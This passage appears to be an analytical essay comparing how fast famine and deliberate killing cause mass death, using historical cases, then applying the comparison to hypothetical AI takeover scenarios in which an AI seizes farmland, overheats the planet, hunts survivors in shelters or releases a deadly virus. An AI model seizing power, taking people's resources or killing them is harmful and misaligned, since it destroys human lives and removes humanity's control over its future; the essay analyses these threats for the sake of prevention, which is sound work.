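Deliberate killing is not always faster than neglect. The Tutsi died more than twenty times as fast as the people of Leningrad, but hunger killed the patients at Le Vinatier faster than the Germans killed the Jews of the Netherlands, whom they first had to register, arrest and transport across Europe. How fast neglect kills depends heavily on whether people can leave to look for food, which neither the patients at Le Vinatier nor the prisoners on Shark Island could do.

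The table exaggerates the difference between famine and genocide. Famine figures usually cover a whole country, including regions that had enough to eat, while genocide figures cover only the group the killers targeted. The roughly 800,000 Tutsi who died made up about 11 percent of Rwanda's population, slightly less than the share of the Irish who died in the famine.

How researchers select cases also distorts comparisons. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) mostly lists famines that killed at least 100,000 people, so it leaves out nearly all the food shortages that someone relieved in time. The hospital and the camp in the table are also among the worst of their kind. A list of the worst cases cannot show how likely a shortage or a threat of massacre is to end in mass death.

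Which of two genocides killed faster can depend on the measure. The mathematician Lewi Stone calculated that the Nazis killed about 14,700 Jews a day in the worst hundred days of 1942, compared with about 8,000 Tutsi a day in Rwanda. Tammes adjusts for the size of each group and gets the opposite order, with 396 deaths a month per 1,000 Tutsi and 223 per 1,000 Jews in the worst three months. Stone's data cover only Jews who were eventually killed, so including survivors would lower the rate for Jews and widen the gap.

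Poor records add more uncertainty. At the height of the Bengal famine of 1943–44, the British minister responsible for India put deaths at about a thousand a week, when the true figure was about forty thousand. But estimates can also be too high. Many people believed that three million North Koreans had starved in the 1990s, while Ó Gráda puts the number well below one million. For China he uses 15 million deaths, and the World Peace Foundation uses 36 million. The higher figure would raise the share in the table to more than 5 percent. Our World in Data, a research website, warns that death tolls for older famines are probably too high and that smaller famines may be missing from the record.

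Campaigns of killing often last longer than famines. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) covers all 43 mass atrocities since 1945 that killed at least 50,000 civilians. According to the World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*, the 16 that ended because the perpetrators had achieved their aims lasted 3.9 years on average, and the rest lasted 7.3. The overall average is about six years, whereas most famines last a year or two. Shooting kills a person faster than hunger does, but killers have to reach their victims, while a drought can affect everyone in a region at once.

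Many people who die in a killing campaign die of neglect. Koch (2024), in *Mass Death, Population Decline, and Deprivation*, examined colonial conquest and the recent wars in the Central African Republic, and found that hunger, disease and poverty caused by the violence killed far more people than the violence itself. A death toll for a massacre can therefore include many people who starved after fleeing it.

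### Who survives

Famine mostly kills young children and people past middle age. It kills men at higher rates than women, probably because women's bodies store more fat. The rich don't starve, but they do die of typhus and other infections that spread during famines. In Leningrad the authorities controlled epidemics, so most of the people who died starved, whereas in Bengal infections caused a large share of the deaths.

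Killers often begin with men who could fight, as the Germans did in Serbia, or keep alive those who can work. In the Dutch data, 43 percent of Jewish men and 36 percent of Jewish women were still alive in September 1943, perhaps because camp officials picked more men for labor. By the end of the war, the figure was 28 percent for both. If labor explains the earlier gap, it delayed some men's deaths but did not make men more likely than women to survive the war.

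Where people lived mattered more. *Mental illness severity and characteristics among holocaust survivor immigrants*, a study of immigrants to Israel, groups countries by the share of their Jews who were murdered. The share was under 30 percent in Denmark, Bulgaria, Italy and France, and at least 85 percent in Poland, Lithuania and Greece.

The share who survive determines how quickly a people can recover. A population that grows by 2.5 percent a year makes up a loss of 12 percent in about five years and a loss of 86 percent in about eighty. Actual recoveries can be slower, as in Ireland, where the population went on falling for decades because people kept emigrating.

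Starvation also damages survivors in ways that death rates don't measure. De Waal describes people who sold their land, turned away hungry nieces and nephews, or left behind parents who could not walk. Some would rather die than beg or steal. He compares this to what the sociologist Orlando Patterson called the "social death" of slaves, who lost their kin, their honor and their independence. So neglect that kills fewer people than a massacre may still destroy a community.

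### How outsiders can tell

A famine develops in stages that outsiders can measure. Rains fail or an army burns the fields, and grain prices rise. Herders sell animals cheaply to buy grain, and families skip meals, sell their tools and leave home. Children lose weight, and then the death rate rises. A healthy adult with no food takes sixty to eighty days to die, longer with a little food, though children die sooner.

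Most aid agencies use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which analysts developed in East Africa in the 2000s. It rates conditions in an area on a five-phase scale. The ratings are based on how severe conditions are now, because the number of deaths and the length of a famine are known only afterward. To classify an area as in famine, analysts normally need evidence that at least 20 percent of households have almost no food, at least 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and disease kill at least 2 people in 10,000 each day.

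That death rate is 0.6 percent a month, about half of Leningrad's average, so a famine is already far advanced by the time it is confirmed. An independent committee therefore also publishes projections and warnings of risk. ABC News' *UN warns hunger will deepen in the Middle East* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the UN's food agencies expected hunger to worsen in 16 countries over the following six months. Warnings can also be revised. The IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) found that the risk of famine among displaced people around the city of Baidoa was receding.

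The system depends on people being free and paid to collect data. In July 2021 the committee set out four scenarios for Tigray, a region that the Ethiopian government was besieging. The worst one came true, but the government kept the IPC from gathering the data to confirm it. The World Peace Foundation noted that the website of FEWS NET, the American early warning service, went offline in February 2025.

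Massacres are harder to warn of than lethal neglect because they have no long middle stage to measure. Researchers can say which countries are at risk, but not which day the killing will start. By one estimate, at least 35,000 people died in less than six hours in Rwanda on April 20, 1994.

### Whether anyone can stop it

Occupied Greece shows that aid can cut a famine short. German requisitions and a British blockade caused mass starvation there in the winter of 1941–42, and the World Peace Foundation puts the famine's death toll at 300,000. Britain then agreed to let food through, and from late summer 1942 Swedish ships brought in about 15,000 tons of Canadian wheat a month. This was only about 70 grams a day for each of some seven million people, but deaths did not return to the first winter's level during the two remaining years of occupation. The wheat does not account for all of the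 improvement, since the worst months had passed before it arrived.

Aid is often slow even when nobody obstructs it. Before the end of 2004, the famine early warning network FEWS NET had listed Niger as needing urgent attention. The UN's World Food Programme called for help in March 2005 but could not attract donors, and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières raised the alarm in April. Television coverage in July brought a rush of aid agencies, and large amounts of food reached the affected regions in August. Ó Gráda doubts that the aid averted a catastrophe and considers the number of deaths negligible, but the World Peace Foundation puts it at 40,000.

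Suppose help always took eight months to arrive, about as long as it did in Niger. At Leningrad's average death rate, 9 percent of the population would have died by then. At Shark Island's rate, 57 percent would have. In Rwanda, the killing would have ended more than four months before help arrived.

Outsiders have seldom stopped mass killing by force. Conley and Hazlett studied 43 atrocities and attribute the end of only four mainly to armed foreign intervention. Three of those four involved a change of regime. No neutral peacekeeping mission ended any of the 43. In 16 cases the perpetrators stayed in power but switched to other methods, sometimes because the drawbacks of killing had become too great. Bellamy (2015) similarly found in *When states go bad* that about half of mass killings by governments ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop.

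Whether outsiders can help depends more on what the stronger party wants than on the method it uses. When nobody wants people to starve, outsiders can send grain without defeating anyone, and even a shipment too small to save everyone saves some. But if a government wants the starvation, rescuers need either its permission or an army, just as they would to stop a massacre. In Tigray, the government could block the aid trucks as well as the data.

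Slow death also gives resisters only a limited advantage. De Waal imagines an enclave of 2 million people, 50,000 of them armed defenders. Because the strongest people starve last, the besiegers would have to starve nearly all the 1,950,000 civilians before hunger defeated the fighters. In practice, he argues, besiegers want hungry civilians to turn against the defenders. People who spend all day searching for food also have little strength left to organize.

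### How slowness hides responsibility

The delays and mixed causes that make famine hard to prosecute also let officials blame the weather, the market or the enemy. De Waal writes that those responsible for famines commonly suppress information and then cite the lack of data as proof that there is no famine. They can also hand out a few rations as evidence of good intentions.

Repeated early warnings make it harder for a government to claim it did not know people would die, though it can still deny that it wanted them to. De Waal suggests treating censorship as a sign of guilt. Doing so could help a prosecutor prove that the government knew, but not that it had the intent genocide requires.

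If people lost their income to AI while markets and governments continued, responsibility could be even harder to assign. One company might have bought the fields and another the electricity, while a parliament cut welfare payments.

### If no help comes and the food does not return

Famines usually end before they kill everyone because the next harvest is better or because help arrives. Ó Gráda finds that very bad harvests have rarely come two years in a row, though somewhat more often than expected by chance. Better transport and international relief have made famines much less deadly. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed an estimated 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022.

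An AI that had taken over the world might leave no outsiders to send food and no fields for the next harvest. Any remaining farmland would have fewer people to feed, but this would save the survivors only if the AI stopped taking more farmland.

If a neglectful actor took half the world's capacity to produce food and then stopped, about half of humanity could live by sharing what was left. If it instead took half of what remained every year, after twenty years there would be enough food for fewer than 10,000 people. If the taking never stopped and no outside help came, neglect would eventually wipe out the population, as active killing would. The Beothuk died out in this way after settlers permanently occupied their coast.

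The population would probably fail before the food ran out, because hungry people have fewer children. During the siege of Leningrad, one delivery in four ended in a stillbirth or the baby's death within a month.

Neglect would still give people some extra time. If half of those alive died each year, people would live about a year and a half longer on average than if the AI killed everyone at once. They could use this time to save others only if they could escape, bargain with the AI, or damage something it valued.

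Early warning would be of little use after such a takeover, because nobody with power would act on it. It could help much more in a gradual economic decline. Officials could watch food prices, wages and the conversion of farmland, and they would still have courts, taxes and police to respond with.

### Shelters and remote places

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even after a worldwide disaster, something would have to kill the last scattered groups before humanity died out. What might kill them depends on whether the AI is targeting people. An AI that killed people because they might build a rival would have to find everyone who could do so. It might ignore a fishing village without computers, at least until searching for the villagers took less effort than guarding against them. Remoteness would protect the villagers less from an AI that overheated the planet, because the heat would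 reach them without the AI having to find them.

A sealed underground shelter would protect people better from an indifferent AI than from one that was hunting them. It could keep out the heat, and an indifferent AI with nothing to fear from the occupants would have no reason to look for them. But every shelter has to release heat, which an AI hunting people might detect with sensors.

At the efficiency assumed earlier, machines need about 1,000 watts to make one person's food, so feeding 10,000 people would take 10 megawatts, the output of a very small power station. Maintaining the shelter would be harder. The occupants would have to cool it, clean the air, and replace every pump and circuit board that wore out for as long as the surface remained uninhabitable, which could be forever if the AI never left. If the AI later mined the surrounding rock, it would destroy the shelter.

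Greenblatt imagines shelters in which the AI itself would keep people alive. Shelters that people built themselves would probably only delay extinction, unless the AI's expansion stopped or moved into space early enough.

The claim that deliberate killing and neglect end the same way is plausible for an AI that keeps using more of the Earth until nothing livable remains. It is much weaker for an AI that takes what it needs and stops, because neglect might then leave millions of people alive, while an AI determined to remove every possible rival might leave nobody.

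### Whether it matters for prevention

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about how many people would die should not change what most people do. For example, if someone raised their estimate of expected deaths after a takeover from 25 to 90 percent, preventing a takeover would still be about as important. Either way, a takeover would leave humans without power and probably make the long-term future much worse.

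A short calculation supports him. Let p be the chance of a takeover and Q the chance that some people survive one. The chance of extinction through a takeover is then p × (1 − Q). If p is 20 percent and Q is 75 percent, this is 5 percent. Halving p cuts it to 2.5 percent and also reduces the chance that humans lose power. Raising Q to 87.5 percent, for instance by building shelters, cuts the chance of extinction by the same amount but leaves the chance that humans lose power unchanged.

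His conclusion depends on how much weight people give to the long-term future. With a 20 percent chance of takeover, expected deaths would be 5 percent of humanity on the lower estimate and 18 percent on the higher. A person who cared mainly about people alive today, and who hoped that AI would cure their diseases, might support building such systems if expected deaths were 5 percent but not if they were 18 percent.

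Greenblatt also mentions a case in which the method matters. Several AI systems might try and fail to take over, and one of them might release a deadly virus because mass deaths would help it. Measures against such attacks could save many lives even if they did not prevent an eventual takeover. Better vaccines, for example, would help against a virus but would not help people who had lost their farms.

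Critch and Tsimerman instead emphasize that human survival logically requires preventing all five kinds of AI-caused extinction in their taxonomy. They think each kind calls for different preventive measures, but they deliberately leave those measures out of their paper because most would involve political choices between security and liberty.

The logical point is correct, but it isn't enough to decide how to divide effort. If there were five independent dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Eliminating one would be well worth doing even though four remain, because it would raise the chance of survival to 66 percent. If one danger were much larger than the others, working on that one first would usually make sense.

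These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Greenblatt writes about what follows a takeover, while Critch and Tsimerman include futures without one. Keeping AI systems from seizing power would prevent both the killing and the neglect that might follow a takeover, but it would not stop companies from buying up farmland or governments from abandoning people without jobs. To protect themselves from those dangers, people would need income, legal rights to land, and political power, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not provide.

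### Killing, letting die and withdrawing aid

People might also care about the difference because they think killing is morally worse than letting die. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot argued that the duty not to harm people is normally stronger than the duty to help them. She thought there was something wrong with people in rich countries who let others starve abroad, but that sending the starving poisoned food would be morally different.

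Foot applied the stronger duty to unintended deaths as well. In one of her examples, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The hospital neither wants nor needs his death, but Foot held that it still may not make the gas. By the same reasoning, an AI that poisoned or overheated people's surroundings as a by-product of industry would be harming them, not merely failing to help them.

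James Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He imagined two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones stands by and watches him drown. Rachels thought that Jones was no better than Smith.

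Rachels's argument fits the German hospital staff who starved patients after the gassing stopped. They wanted the patients dead, and it would be strange to think better of them for starving patients rather than gassing them. But his example may prove less than he thought, because both men in it have the same murderous motive, which could hide a difference that matters in other cases. Few people would judge letting a stranger die by declining to donate a kidney as harshly as killing someone for a kidney.

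Withdrawal of subsistence is a difficult case for both sides because the stronger party acts, but its act is to stop helping. Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993) that whether withdrawing aid counts as killing or letting die depends largely on who provided the aid and whether it still needed that person's effort. A boy who has been holding back the sea with a finger in a dike lets people drown if he takes his finger out. But if a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the victim's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills the victim. A worker who seals a leaking pipe and removes the seal a year later also kills the people the leak poisons, because his aid was already complete.

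On this account, an AI that took over a river or a wheat field would be killing the people who depended on it, since they had not needed the AI's help. An AI that stopped running farms it had built and operated itself would look more like the boy at the dike. The second judgment changes if the AI had first displaced the farmers who could have fed everyone, because it would then have removed a protection that other people had provided and replaced it with one that only the AI could maintain.

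None of these arguments would move an indifferent AI, and it is less clear whether they could be used to judge one. A flood does no wrong when it drowns a village, because it cannot respond to reasons. An AI, however, might understand every argument about killing and give it no weight. Philosophers disagree about whether a human psychopath with similar indifference is fully responsible, and the same dispute would arise about such an AI. The people who built and released the AI would be easier to judge. If they had good reason to expect the deaths, they could hardly claim to have only let them happen, since they started the process that caused them.

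The distinction also affects what developers should try to teach an AI before it has much power. A rule against killing would not be enough if the AI could obey it while letting food deliveries stop. A strict duty to prevent every avoidable death would be too broad, because the AI might decide that it could fulfill it only by taking control of people's lives.
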